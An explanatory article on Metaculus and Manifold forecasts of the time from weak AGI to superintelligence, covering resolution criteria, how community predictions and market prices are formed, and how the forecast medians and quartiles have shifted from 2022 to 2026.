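# Forecasts of the time from AGI to superintelligence on Metaculus and prediction markets

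## What is an interval forecast, and why ask for one?

An interval forecast is a prediction of how much time will pass between two milestones, while a date forecast is a prediction of when a single milestone will happen. Statisticians also use "interval forecast" in a different sense, for any forecast given as a range. In artificial intelligence, the two milestones are usually artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. Several hundred people have estimated the time between them on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, and users can bet on it on Manifold, a prediction market that runs on points.

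Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. Andy Matuschak, in his working notes on the subject, calls the term "essentially ambiguous" and defends the controversial view that OpenAI's GPT-4 was already a weak and slow AGI, because it did about as well as a well-educated teenager on short intellectual tasks. On forecasting platforms, someone eventually has to rule on whether the event happened, so each question has resolution criteria, the written rules for when and how to settle it. Metaculus has an easier set for "weak AGI" and a harder set, which includes a robotics task, for "strong AGI". Both questions were still open on 26 October 2026.

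Superintelligence is AI at or above the level of the best humans at essentially every task. AGI can fall well short of this. A system that could replace a competent accountant, programmer and translator would be general, but it might still perform worse than the best person in each of those jobs. Some questions use a narrower end point, the superintelligent oracle, which is superhuman at answering questions but need not act in the world.

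Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, called fast or slow depending on how long it takes. The usual argument for a fast takeoff is that AI systems able to do AI research would speed up the development of their successors. The usual reply is that research also needs computing hardware and experiments, which may not speed up as much. An interval forecast estimates the length of takeoff, so it puts this disagreement in numerical terms. It also distinguishes two events that people often conflate. As Matuschak points out, the date of AGI and the date of superintelligence are separate questions, though in a fast takeoff the two dates may be close together.

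The length of the interval matters because it determines how long people have to prepare for superintelligence once AGI exists. If the interval is ten years, developers can test several generations of human-level systems before building anything much stronger, legislatures can pass laws and amend those that fail, and a government that decides the whole course is a mistake can still change it. If it is two months, almost all of this has to happen before AGI arrives, based on weaker systems that may behave differently. Two people who agree that AGI will come in 2030 can therefore still disagree about how urgent the preparations are.

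This argument has limits. The time after AGI is useful only if people notice that AGI has arrived, and the dispute over GPT-4 suggests they may not agree that it has. Preparation can also begin before AGI, so a short interval does not by itself mean there is no time to prepare.

### From individual forecasts to a community prediction

On a question such as "how many months?", a Metaculus forecaster uses sliders to draw a curve that spreads probability over all the possible answers, rather than submitting a single number. According to *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024), the curve can combine up to five bell-like shapes (logistic distributions), each with its own weight. Somebody who thinks that superintelligence will follow either within weeks or only after decades can draw a curve with two peaks.

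Metaculus then merges the curves into a "community prediction". According to its *FAQ*, Metaculus keeps only each person's latest forecast, leaves out bots by default, and ranks the forecasts from oldest to newest. The forecast with rank *n* gets a weight proportional to e^√n, so newer forecasts count for more. For a numerical question, the community prediction is the weighted average of the individual curves.

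In this invented example, five people forecast the number of months from AGI to superintelligence, on a question with an upper limit of 600 months. Each row gives the probability a forecaster assigns to superintelligence arriving within the stated time.

| Forecaster, oldest forecast first | Within 6 months | Within 24 months | Within 120 months | Within 600 months | Beyond 600 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
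| Ada | 0% | 10% | 40% | 70% | 30% |
| Ben | 5% | 25% | 60% | 85% | 15% |
| Chloe | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 5% |
| Dev | 40% | 75% | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| Eli | 60% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Average, equal weights | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 10% |
| Average, newer forecasts weighted more | 34% | 62% | 84% | 94% | 6% |

In the equal-weight row, half of the probability lies below 24 months, so the median is 24 months. A quarter lies below 6 months and three quarters below 120, so these are the lower and upper quartiles. Metaculus would display this as "24 months (6 - 120)", the same form as the "28.1 months (8.45 - 117)" it showed for its main interval question on 26 October 2026.

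The range in brackets holds only the middle half of the probability, so if a group's forecasts are well calibrated, the true answer should fall outside the range half the time. The width of the range reflects each forecaster's own uncertainty as well as disagreement between forecasters. Chloe's own forecast is spread widely, so the community curve would stay wide even if all five people agreed with her.

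The last column matters because many questions have an open upper limit, so forecasters can put probability beyond the end of the scale. In Metaculus' *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021), the scale ends at 600 months, or fifty years. In Metaculus' older *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020), which is about an oracle, it ends at 360 months. Past the limit, the platform collects only the total probability, so it can't distinguish a forecaster who expects sixty years from one who expects six hundred. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that an answer above the limit is scored as if the question had been a yes-or-no question about whether the value would exceed the limit.

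For this reason nobody can compute an average interval from the published figures, but it would be far above the median. In the example, the median is 24 months, while the 10% chance of an interval beyond 600 months would alone add at least 60 months to the average. A forecast with a median of two years can therefore include a 10% chance that the second milestone comes more than 50 years after the first.

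Giving later forecasts more weight lowers the median from 24 months to roughly 13, with interpolation on a logarithmic scale. Eli, who expects a short interval, forecast last and so gets about 32% of the total weight, while Ada gets about 9%. If the same five people had made the same forecasts in the opposite order, the median would have been about 48 months.

Each newcomer has less effect as the number of forecasters grows. Metaculus's rule of thumb is that about √*N* of a question's *N* forecasters have to update to move the community prediction substantially. The main interval question had 357 forecasters on 26 October 2026, so about 19 would have to update. Under the weighting formula, the newest 19 forecasts would carry about 42% of the weight.

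"Newest" here refers to the order in which forecasts were made. A forecast loses weight only when other people forecast after it, no matter how old it gets. Metaculus also withdraws a forecast automatically unless its owner renews it, but the default period is 10% of the question's lifetime. The main interval question opened in December 2021 and closes in January 2150, which makes that period almost thirteen years, so this does very little to remove stale forecasts.

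Metaculus's scoring gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe, at least when they expect the question to resolve and be scored. It uses a logarithmic score, which depends on the height of the forecaster's curve at the true answer. The *Scores FAQ* illustrates the incentive with a die. Someone who believes that a six has a one-in-six chance gets the best expected score by saying so, and does worse on average by saying 5% or 30%.

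### What a market price measures

Traders in a prediction market buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, rather than stating a distribution. The price of a share serves as the probability. Manifold is a play-money market whose currency, mana, has no cash value. Its *FAQ* explains the basic mechanism. A YES share pays one mana if the answer turns out to be yes, so a price of 0.30 mana implies a probability of 30%. A trader who believes the true chance is 40% expects to gain 0.10 mana per share and therefore buys, and an automated market maker raises the price in response. Buying stops when nobody with mana to spare still thinks the share is cheap.

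The market price depends on how much people bet as well as on what they think. Suppose the five forecasters above trade on whether superintelligence will follow AGI within 24 months. Their probabilities run from Ada's 10% to Eli's 90%, and the plain average is 50%. In a standard theoretical model, where each trader bets to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, the price settles at the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by wealth. If Eli owns 60% of the mana and the others own 10% each, the price is 70%. Weighting by wealth is a strength if Eli got rich by being right, but a weakness if Eli is merely keen or bought the mana.

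Market prices also move for reasons that have little to do with the future. Liquidity, the money available to trade against, determines how far a single bet shifts the price, and Manifold says that markets with more of it are typically more trustworthy. In a discussion of *Predictive performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets*, one participant attributed Manifold's brief price spikes mostly to inexperienced traders who did not understand this effect, and added that other traders quickly corrected the spikes. A bet on something decades away also locks up mana that could earn a return elsewhere. A version of Manifold's *FAQ* from before the 2024 US election described daily loans to traders as a remedy for this problem.

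A single yes-or-no market also gives only one point on the distribution, such as the chance of an interval of six months or less. It does not give a median or quartiles, and a reader would need a series of markets with different cut-offs to recover the whole distribution. On Manifold, the person who created a market normally decides how it resolves, so the price may partly reflect guesses about that person's judgement.

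### Three ways to ask about the interval

The most obvious approach is to ask for the interval itself. Forecasters then do the hard part, working out how the two milestones depend on each other, and their answers need no further arithmetic. But a direct question combines the forecasts for every possible AGI arrival date into one distribution. A forecaster may expect a gap of six months if AGI comes in 2028 and ten years if it comes in 2045, and the published curve does not show which part of the probability comes from which case.

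A platform can instead take the earlier milestone as given and ask what the world will look like some time afterwards. Metaculus has a series of questions that begin "Five years after AGI". If forecasters give a 30% chance that an event will have happened by then, their forecast is one point on the cumulative probability curve for the interval between AGI and the event. These questions work well for measurable consequences, such as economic growth, but they need a rule for when the condition fails. Manifold can cancel a conditional market and return the mana, and Metaculus annuls the branch of a conditional pair that did not come about.

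The remaining approach is to forecast the two dates separately and let the reader subtract. This uses the most popular questions, which have many more forecasters than the interval questions, but the result can be badly misleading. Suppose three futures are equally likely. In the first, AGI arrives in 2027 and superintelligence in 2050. In the second, the dates are 2030 and 2031, and in the third, they are 2040 and 2041. The median date is 2030 for AGI and 2041 for superintelligence, a difference of eleven years. But the gap is one year in two of the three futures, so the median interval is one year. Subtraction fails here because the interval depends on which AGI date goes with which superintelligence date, and separate forecasts don't include that information.

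The main questions of each kind are these:

- Asking for the interval directly: Metaculus on the months from weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI, and Metaculus on the months from weak AGI to the first superintelligent oracle. A related Metaculus question asks how many years separate AGI from the first 25% jump in world economic output. Manifold has a yes-or-no market on whether six months or fewer will pass between the points at which its users' polls declare AGI and superintelligence.
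- Asking what follows, given AGI: the "Five years after AGI" series on Metaculus, which includes questions on world economic growth, employment in the United States and human extinction.
- Asking for separate dates: the Metaculus questions on when the first weakly general and the first general AI system will be announced. Comparing these two gives the distance from weak to strong AGI, which is only part of the way to superintelligence.

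## What has to happen for the clock to start and stop?

In the two Metaculus questions that ask directly for the interval, the clock starts at weak AGI. In one, it stops at a superintelligent oracle, and in the other, at an AI that can do anything people could do in 2021. Weak AGI is defined by a short list of tests that a typical college-educated person could pass easily, though an AI can be extraordinary in some ways and still fail one of them.

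### Weak and strong AGI

In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, Anthony (2020) asked when a single system would pass four tests. Metaculus's question about strong AGI lists four harder tests. Neither clock starts with strong AGI, but comparing the two lists shows how low the requirements for starting the clocks are.

| Ability | Weak AGI | Strong AGI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
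| Language and knowledge | At least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge | At least 90% on average across exam-style questions in many subjects |
| Mathematics or programming | 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam | At least 90% on interview-level programming problems, with one answer per problem |
| Action | Learning the game Montezuma's Revenge and exploring all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a large scale model of a Ferrari racing car from instructions |

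The Loebner Prize was an annual contest in which chatbots tried to pass for human. A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun whose meaning can only be worked out by common sense. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. For the SAT, the system sees only images of the exam pages, and its training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game from the 1980s, the system gets the picture on the screen and the standard controls. The game is hard for software that learns by trial and error because the player has to make many correct moves before scoring.

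The system must also be "unified", so the program that takes the SAT or plays the game must also be able to discuss what it is doing, for instance by explaining how it reached an answer or how far it has got in the game. This rules out a combination of four specialised programs.

These tests looked harder a few years ago. The Metaculus community prediction was 60% for *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* and 70% for *Will an AI system do credibly well on a full math SAT*, which had a 2025 deadline. Both questions had closed to new forecasts by December 2024.

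Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised* has a copy of the strong criteria from 26 February 2026. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a market that mirrors the Metaculus question, has an earlier version, which also required the system to score at least 75% in every subject. The 2026 text has no such minimum, so a system that scores below 75% in one subject can now qualify.

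Judges in the strong Turing test must ask difficult questions and try to unmask the machine. One successful demonstration is enough if Metaculus's administrators think the test was well designed. The rules don't specify how many judges the machine has to fool. A later Metaculus question, on the Turing test alone, requires at least half the judges to rate the AI as more human than at least a fifth of the human participants.

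The strong question resolves as soon as someone demonstrates a system that passes all the tests, developers state confidently and credibly that their system would pass, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts decides by majority vote. The official date is the day the system and its capabilities were first publicly described, which may be long before the question resolves.

Some people think even the strong tests are too easy. The creator of Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* worried that a rigid model that can't create new capabilities for itself might still pass them. The market had only seven traders, so its price isn't much evidence.

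### Has the clock started?

Metaculus still listed the weak AGI question as open on 26 October 2026, with a median date of 3 September 2027. In February 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with passing the Winograd test and GPT-4 with passing the SAT. By his count, the Atari game was the only test left.

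That is a second-hand summary of a social media post, and it counts the tests as passed by combining results from three different models, although the rules require one system to pass them all. I don't expect this requirement to cause a long delay, since newer models are better overall.

 The details of the individual tests could cause more trouble.

GPT-4.5 has arguably passed the Turing test. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego reports that in a study there in March 2025, judges identified it as the human 73% of the time, much more often than they identified the actual humans. An ordinary commercial chatbot would probably do worse, because developers train chatbots to admit that they are AIs and to refuse dangerous requests, and judges can recognize an AI by either habit. The result therefore depends partly on whether the testers may use a model without those habits.

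Developers train language models on much of the public internet, which contains far more than ten SAT exams. Read strictly, the limit on SAT exams in the training data therefore probably disqualifies most leading models, however good they are at mathematics. Mollick seems to ignore the limit in his count. A sensible judge might do the same, since testing a model on a newly written exam would serve the limit's purpose just as well.

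The rules for Montezuma's Revenge limit the hours of play but not the preparation, so a developer could train a system on very similar games and count only the last 100 hours. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) sets a much harder test, with a limit of less than 30 minutes. In November 2025, its 62 forecasters estimated that a system would pass by 29 April 2026. If both questions count learning in the same way, a system should have passed the 100-hour version by then too, but the weak AGI question was still open six months later. The forecasters may have been too optimistic. It is also possible that nobody has properly run the 100-hour test on a system that passes the other three tests, since AI companies have little to gain from testing their systems on a forty-year-old game under Metaculus' rules.

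Johnson reports that four scholars at UC San Diego, from philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science, concluded that current language models are already AGI by reasonable standards. If they are right, the time from AGI to superintelligence has begun in the ordinary sense, though not by Metaculus's measure.

### The two end points

Matthew Barnett wrote the older interval question, which Metaculus opened on 5 May 2020. The interval ends with the first superintelligent oracle. An oracle, in the usual sense of the word, does not need to have a robot body, play games or pass for human.

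The newer question, by the user casens, opened on Metaculus on 30 December 2021 and has a much more demanding end point. The AI must be able to perform any task that humans could perform in 2021, at least as well as the best humans in each domain. The examples include professional e-sports, physical sports, cooking and serving food, psychotherapy, original art, software and AI design, and scientific discoveries that could have won a Nobel Prize in 2021. The standard stays at the 2021 level even if people later become more capable with the help of AI.

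The AI can design sub-agents to do tasks for it, such as one robot that beats professional footballers and another that performs brain surgery, and neither robot needs the other's skill. The AI qualifies if it could learn or invent the capacity for any given task in less than seven days, with internet access and about the same computing power and other resources as other AIs of its time.

The seven-day allowance makes the end point depend on the wider economy. If capable robot bodies are common by then, the AI may only have to write software for them. If they are rare, even a brilliant designer might struggle to get a football-playing robot built within a week, and it is unclear whether a finished design would count as having the capacity.

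The physical tasks also lengthen the interval. Even if an AI could outdo every scientist, programmer and therapist, the clock would keep running until it could also produce a good enough footballer. Many people use "superintelligence" to mean intellectual ability alone, and forecasters who do will probably give too short an answer to this question.

"Any task" can't be entirely literal, because humans could give birth in 2021 and nobody thinks superintelligence requires that. Whoever resolves the question will have to decide which failures matter. Deciding when the interval starts requires much less judgment, because the rules list four tests with mostly numerical thresholds.

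### Which milestone implies which?

The natural order is weak AGI, then strong AGI, then superintelligence. The rules don't quite guarantee it.

Superintelligence in casens's sense nearly implies strong AGI, because assembling a model car, solving programming problems and passing for human in conversation are all things that some people could do in 2021. However, the strong criteria require a unified system, not one "cobbled together" from specialised parts, while a superintelligent AI may rely on specialised sub-agents. This difference is small, because an AI that can design such sub-agents could presumably also explain what they are doing.

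Superintelligence also comes close to implying weak AGI, except for the SAT rule. The rule restricts what developers put in the training data, so an AI can't satisfy it by being more capable. On a strict reading, a superintelligent AI could exist for years without weak AGI having arrived.

Despite the names, strong AGI does not imply weak AGI. The strong tests include no video game and don't require the system to learn anything new within a limited time, so a system could assemble the Ferrari and still fail at Montezuma's Revenge. Weak AGI doesn't imply strong AGI either, since the weak tests involve no robotics.

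An oracle would not necessarily be either kind of AGI. It could answer every question and still fail both action tests, and it might also fail the Turing tests if its answers were far too good to be a human's. A general superintelligence, however, should be able to serve as an oracle. It strictly only has to match the best humans in each field, but a single system that did so would answer a wider range of questions than any person can.

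In autumn 2024, 149 forecasters on Haifisch's Metaculus question, *Will an oracle superintelligence be developed before a general superintelligence?*, gave a 77% chance that the oracle would come first. If every general superintelligence is also an oracle, the general kind can't come strictly first, so the other 23% presumably covers mainly cases where the first system to qualify as either qualifies as both.

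### Can the clock stop before it starts?

The interval can be negative for the oracle question. By autumn 2026, AI systems had solved mathematical problems that had defeated specialists for decades, and the weak AGI question was still open. An oracle would also need to answer questions in medicine, history or economics, where nobody can check the answer with a proof, but AI could make progress on those questions before any system meets the Atari game requirement for weak AGI. If a company announced an oracle in April and a system first met the weak AGI criteria in October, the interval would be minus six months.

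Neither interval question allows a negative answer, which would mean that the second event came before the first. Both scales begin at 0.033 months, or one day, and everything shorter goes into a single category. An oracle that arrives twelve hours after weak AGI therefore falls into the same category as one that arrives five years before it. Metaculus could have allowed negative answers, as it does in its question about economic growth, whose wording includes "How many years before (or after) AGI is developed".

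Forecasters have put little probability in this bottom category. On the oracle question, it held 3.9% in December 2024. On the superintelligent AI question, Metaculus reported 2.1% in November 2024 and 1.2% in July 2025. It makes sense that the oracle's share is larger, since an oracle can more easily come first. All three figures predate the mathematical results of 2026, and they include the probability forecasters put on one system meeting both sets of criteria on the same day.

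The shares may also be low because of the wording. Both questions ask what happens "after" weak AGI, so a forecaster might assume that Metaculus would annul the question if the order were reversed. An annulled question earns no score, so that forecaster would consider only the cases where weak AGI comes first. Others may not have read the criteria closely enough to notice that the order can reverse.

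The same beliefs about AI can produce very different forecasts, depending on whether the forecaster expects a negative interval to annul the question or to count as "less than a day". A forecaster might give a 30% chance that the oracle comes first and, if weak AGI comes first, have a lower quartile of 6 months and a median of 24 months for the interval. If they expect annulment, they would submit the 24-month median. If they expect a negative interval to count as "less than a day", they would put 30% in the bottom category and need only another 20 points out of the remaining 70 to reach the median. Since 20/70 is about 29%, the median would fall just above the 6-month lower quartile, at roughly 7 months.

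### What if the start is late?

An interval can also be short because the clock started late. Suppose a superintelligent AI arrives in January 2032. If the official date of weak AGI is January 2027, the interval is 60 months. If no system gets credit for the Atari game until January 2031, the interval is 12 months, even if AI has developed in the same way. Someone who looked only at the second figure would conclude that takeoff had been fast.

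The strong AGI rules allow backdating, so a committee could decide in 2031 that a system from 2027 had qualified all along. The same procedure for weak AGI would restore the 60-month interval. But the date depends on the first public description of the system "and its capabilities". If a company released a model in 2027 and nobody reported its skill at Montezuma's Revenge until 2031, one could argue for either year.

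In the snapshot of 26 October 2026, forecasters placed a quarter of the probability for weak AGI before 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed. Stale forecasts probably account for part of this, but some forecasters may think that an existing system will eventually qualify, which would make a past date a reasonable forecast.

### What if the first AGI is secret?

The interval questions refer to the time after weak AGI "is created", but the question that defines weak AGI is about when it will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". These dates would differ if a company or government built AGI and kept it secret.

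*50 years after the first AGI becomes publicly known*, a Metaculus question by the user uganda, asks how many hours will have passed between the first AGI coming online and the public learning of it, according to the consensus of historians. In autumn 2024, the median of 60 forecasters was 1,207 hours, or about 50 days. The middle half of the probability ran from 221 hours (nine days) to 5,321 hours (a little over seven months), and 16.8% lay beyond 10,000 hours (almost fourteen months). Historians may not use the four weak AGI tests, so these figures are only a rough guide to how late the Metaculus clock might start.

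A delay of 50 days makes little difference to an interval of several years, but it matters much more if superintelligence follows AGI within months. Secrecy may also be more likely in that case, because a company making very rapid progress has more to hide and outsiders have less time to find out.

Secrecy can affect the end of the interval as well, so the official length depends on the difference between the two delays in disclosure. If a company creates AGI in March 2029, reveals it in October and creates superintelligence in December, the true length is nine months. The official length is two months if the company announces the superintelligence at once, but nine months if it keeps that secret for seven months too. If it announces both systems on the same day in December, the official length is zero, which can only be recorded on the Metaculus scale as less than a day.

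## How long do Metaculus forecasters expect the interval to be?

In the newest snapshot, the median Metaculus forecast for the time from weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI was 28.1 months. Forecasters gave a one-in-four chance that it would take less than eight and a half months, and the same chance that it would take more than 117 months, almost ten years. The latest median for the superintelligent oracle, from March 2026, was almost the same at 28.8 months, but with a wider range.

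Intervals in this table are in months, and dashes mark missing figures. The scale ends at 600 months for superintelligent AI and 360 months for the oracle.

| End point | Snapshot | Median | Quartiles | Beyond the scale | Forecasters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superintelligent AI | 2022 | 41 | – | – | – |
| | About the start of 2024 | 25.8 | – | – | – |
| | September 2024 | 48 | – | – | – |
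| | November 2024 | 42.2 | 12.1 - 142 | 10.7% | 283 |
| | July 2025 | 29.9 | 8.2 - 120 | 12.1% | 320 |
| | August to October 2025 | 32.3 | – | – | 332 |
| | About 24 October 2025 | 32.6 | – | – | 332 |
| | About 30 October 2025 | 32.8 | 9.5 - 135 | – | 332 |
| | March 2026 | 34.5 | 9.4 - 124 | – | – |
| | July to October 2026 | 28.1 | 8.5 - 117 | – | 357 |
| Oracle | September 2024 | 20.8 | – | – | – |
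| | December 2024 | 19.7 | 4.5 - 119 | 16.1% | 231 |
| | January 2025 | 20.9 | 5.3 - 115 | 15.6% | 231 |
| | February to March 2025 | 19.1 | 5.0 - 98 | 14.6% | 233 |
| | October 2025 | 22.4 | 5.0 - 159 | – | 240 |
| | March 2026 | 28.8 | 5.9 - 173 | – | – |

The two oldest figures come from people who quoted Metaculus at the time. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave the 41-month figure in *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries*, an essay excerpted on the archive page *Superintelligence*. The undated forum post *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, probably from around the start of 2024, gives 25.82 months. The table misses most of the oracle question's history because its figures for that question begin more than four years after it opened.

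The date of the newest figures is also uncertain. They come from a copy of a Metaculus page dated 26 October 2026, but a search index listed the same AGI medians under 26 July, so they may be three months older. If so, they predate the mathematical results of autumn 2026. The lower quartile for weak AGI, 23 September 2026, would also have been in the future at the time, so it would not be a sign of stale forecasts.

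### From under a month to over fifty years

The upper quartile in the newest snapshot is about 14 times the lower quartile. A distribution this wide is easier to understand on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios. The middle of the distribution is close to symmetric on this scale, because the median is 3.3 times the lower quartile and the upper quartile is 4.2 times the median. Measured in months, it is very lopsided, with the lower quartile 20 months below the median and the upper quartile 89 months above it.

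In July 2025, Metaculus also showed how much probability lay off each end of the scale, which makes a fuller breakdown possible.

| Time from weak AGI to superintelligent AI | Probability | Average per month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less than a day, or negative | 1.2% | – |
| 1 day to 8.2 months | 23.8% | 2.9% |
| 8.2 to 29.9 months | 25% | 1.2% |
| 29.9 to 120 months | 25% | 0.28% |
| 120 to 600 months | 12.9% | 0.03% |
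| More than 600 months | 12.1% | – |

In these forecasts, superintelligence is about a hundred times as likely to arrive in an average month of the first band as in an average month between the tenth and fiftieth years. The forecasts therefore don't cluster around the median of two and a half years, and the most likely month is much earlier.

Interpolating between the newest snapshot's published quartiles on a logarithmic scale gives roughly a 32% chance that superintelligence follows weak AGI within one year and a 63% chance that it follows within five. Whether that counts as a fast takeoff depends on the definition, but it leaves a substantial chance of a slow one.

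Forecasters gave very short and very long intervals more probability than a bell curve fitted to the July 2025 quartiles on a logarithmic scale would. They put 12.1% on an interval longer than 600 months, compared with about 7% under the fitted curve, and 1.2% on one shorter than a day, compared with 0.03%.

Forecasters who think that superintelligence as Metaculus defines it is impossible, or that governments will permanently ban it, also have to put that probability beyond 600 months (50 years). Nearly half of the probability beyond ten years was also beyond fifty. This suggests that the long forecasts reflect a belief that something will stop progress more than a belief that progress will be slow but steady, although the figures alone don't show which forecasters had in mind.

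With a distribution like this, the expected remaining wait can grow as time passes, because the failure of superintelligence to arrive early is evidence that the interval is long. Suppose that 30 months have passed since weak AGI arrived and there is no superintelligence. Half of the July 2025 distribution is now ruled out, and the median of what remains is 120 months after weak AGI. Without any other news, a person who accepted the forecast should now expect to wait another 90 months, three times as long as they expected at the start.

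In practice, after 30 months people would know much more about how fast AI was improving, and they would update on that instead of relying on an old curve. But the calculation shows why "30 months" is not a countdown that begins when weak AGI is announced.

### Is the oracle really closer?

In late 2024, the median Metaculus forecast was 19.7 months for an oracle and 42.2 months for superintelligent AI. Most forecasters on Haifisch's question also thought the oracle would come first. One would expect this order, because an oracle needs no physical skills, while the superintelligent AI must also be able to cook and play football.

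The difference between the two medians has since shrunk, from about 22 months in late 2024 to 10 months in October 2025 and 6 months in March 2026. The interval to superintelligent AI got shorter while the interval to the oracle got longer. A growing belief that the physical tasks will add little time could explain why the difference shrank, but not why forecasters now expect the oracle to take longer than they did before.

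The upper quartiles are harder to defend. If a general superintelligence can also serve as an oracle, the oracle can't arrive later, so its upper quartile should be no higher. Metaculus's figures from late 2024 were consistent with this, at 119 months for the oracle in December and 142 for superintelligent AI in November. By October 2025 the order had reversed, with 159 months for the oracle and 135 for superintelligent AI.

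By March 2026 the conflict was larger. Forecasters gave a 75% chance that superintelligent AI would exist within 124 months of weak AGI, but interpolation gives only about a 70% chance of the oracle within the same period. These two numbers are inconsistent unless forecasters think an AI could match the best humans at everything and still not qualify as an oracle.

The most likely explanation is that the two questions have different forecasters. In October 2025, the oracle question had 240 forecasters and the other had 332, and nobody has to answer both or keep their answers consistent. A small shift in probability can also move the oracle question's upper quartile a lot. In early 2025, Metaculus showed that quartile at 97.8 months, with 14.6% of the probability beyond 360 months, so only about 10% was spread across the more than twenty years in between. If that 10% was spread evenly on the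 logarithmic scale, moving about four percentage points from before 98 months to beyond 159 months would have been enough to raise the quartile to its October value.

Seven more people had forecast on the oracle question by October. Under Metaculus's weighting formula, forecasts made since the early-2025 snapshot would carry at least 22% of the weight, enough to produce a four-point shift. The lower quartile, however, stayed at 5.0 months, compared with 5.3 in January, when the question had 231 forecasters. Across these snapshots, the forecast chance of an oracle within about five months of weak AGI therefore changed much less than the chance of one taking over a decade.

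### Have forecasters changed their minds?

The median forecast for the interval from AGI to superintelligent AI fell by a third between November 2024 and the newest snapshot, from 42.2 months to 28.1. The group of forecasters also changed over that period, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that individual forecasters now expect a faster takeoff than they did before.

At least 74 people joined the question in that time. Metaculus gives newer forecasts more weight, so the newest 74 of the 357 carry about 89% of the total, and forecasts from November 2024 or earlier carry at most 11%. The whole fall could have come from newcomers who expected a shorter interval than earlier forecasters did, or it could have come from earlier forecasters who revised their estimates. Metaculus does not publish the figures needed to tell which happened on this question, so the series is better read as a succession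 of overlapping polls than as one group's changing opinion.

Most of the fall had happened by July 2025, when the median was 29.9 months. Since then it has risen to 34.5 and fallen back to 28.1, without a clear trend. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, a page of questions on the course of AI, showed it at 32.3 months between August and October 2025. The 12 people who joined between July and late October of that year would have accounted for about 30% of the weight, so they could easily have caused a change of three or four months.

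Over a longer period, the median has both risen and fallen. It was 41 months in 2022, around 26 in early 2024, and 48 in September 2024, the last according to a sidebar to uganda's question about secret AGI. The newest value is only slightly above the early 2024 one, so forecasters appear to be converging on a short interval only if the series starts in September 2024.

### The interval and the AGI dates

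Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have moved much more visibly. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a post about a forecasting tournament, the Metaculus medians on 31 October 2022 were 2028 for weak AGI and 2040 for strong AGI. Less than five months later, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) reported medians of roughly 2025 and 2033.

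| Snapshot | Interval to superintelligent AI | Weak AGI | Strong AGI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About the start of 2024 | 25.8 months | 14 April 2026 | 26 January 2031 |
| September 2024 | 48 months | 13 April 2028 | – |
| November 2024 | 42.2 months | 2 October 2027 | about January 2032 |
| About 30 October 2025 | 32.8 months | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| July to October 2026 | 28.1 months | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

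During 2024 the interval and the weak AGI date moved together. Between the first two rows, forecasters pushed weak AGI back by two years and lengthened the interval by 22 months. We would expect this if people had a general opinion about how fast AI was progressing and applied it to both questions.

The pattern then broke down. From November 2024 to October 2025, the interval shortened by more than nine months, while the weak AGI median moved by only two weeks, in the opposite direction. The strong AGI median was around the beginning of 2032 in late 2024, according to Metaculus, and had moved earlier, to April 2030, by about February 2025, according to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020). By the end of October it had moved later, to 2033, and in the newest snapshot it is in 2030. Between October and the newest snapshot, the strong AGI median moved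 31 months earlier, while the interval shortened by less than five months.

These movements are not fully comparable, because a date forecast can become outdated just because time passes, while an interval forecast can stay at 28 months for as long as the event it is measured from has not happened. In early 2024 the median date for weak AGI was April 2026. The question was still open after that month, so forecasters had to choose a later date even if they had learned nothing else. An unchanged date can also hide a change in how long forecasters expect to wait. The weak AGI median was in September or October 2027 in three of the snapshots, but that was 35 months away in the first of them and 10 to 13 months away in the newest.

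Comparing the spreads avoids some of this difficulty, and it suggests that forecasters have become considerably more certain about when AGI will arrive but hardly any more certain about how long superintelligence will take after that. At the end of October 2025, the quartiles for strong AGI shown on a sidebar to Anthony's question ran from October 2028 to June 2045, almost 17 years. In the newest snapshot they run from March 2028 to October 2036, about eight and a half years. For weak AGI the range shrank from about five years to three. For the interval between AGI and superintelligence, the ratio of the upper quartile to the lower barely changed, from 14.3 to 13.8.

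Each new model gives forecasters some information about how far AI is from passing the weak AGI tests. Evidence about the interval is harder to get, because nobody has observed what happens after AGI, and progress may not continue at the same speed afterward.

Forecasters have given few public reasons for their numbers. Between November 2024 and the newest snapshot, the question on superintelligent AI gained 74 forecasters but only four comments, going from 47 to 51. Metaculus also lets users list "key factors" and vote on how much they matter, but in July 2025 this question had none. On Anthony's question about weak AGI, the two most popular factors in October 2025 were a Chinese war against Taiwan (27 votes), which was supposed to make AGI arrive earlier, and an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna (22 votes), which was supposed to delay it. Power grid delays and export controls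 on chips had no votes.

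## What do prediction markets say about a jump from AGI to superintelligence?

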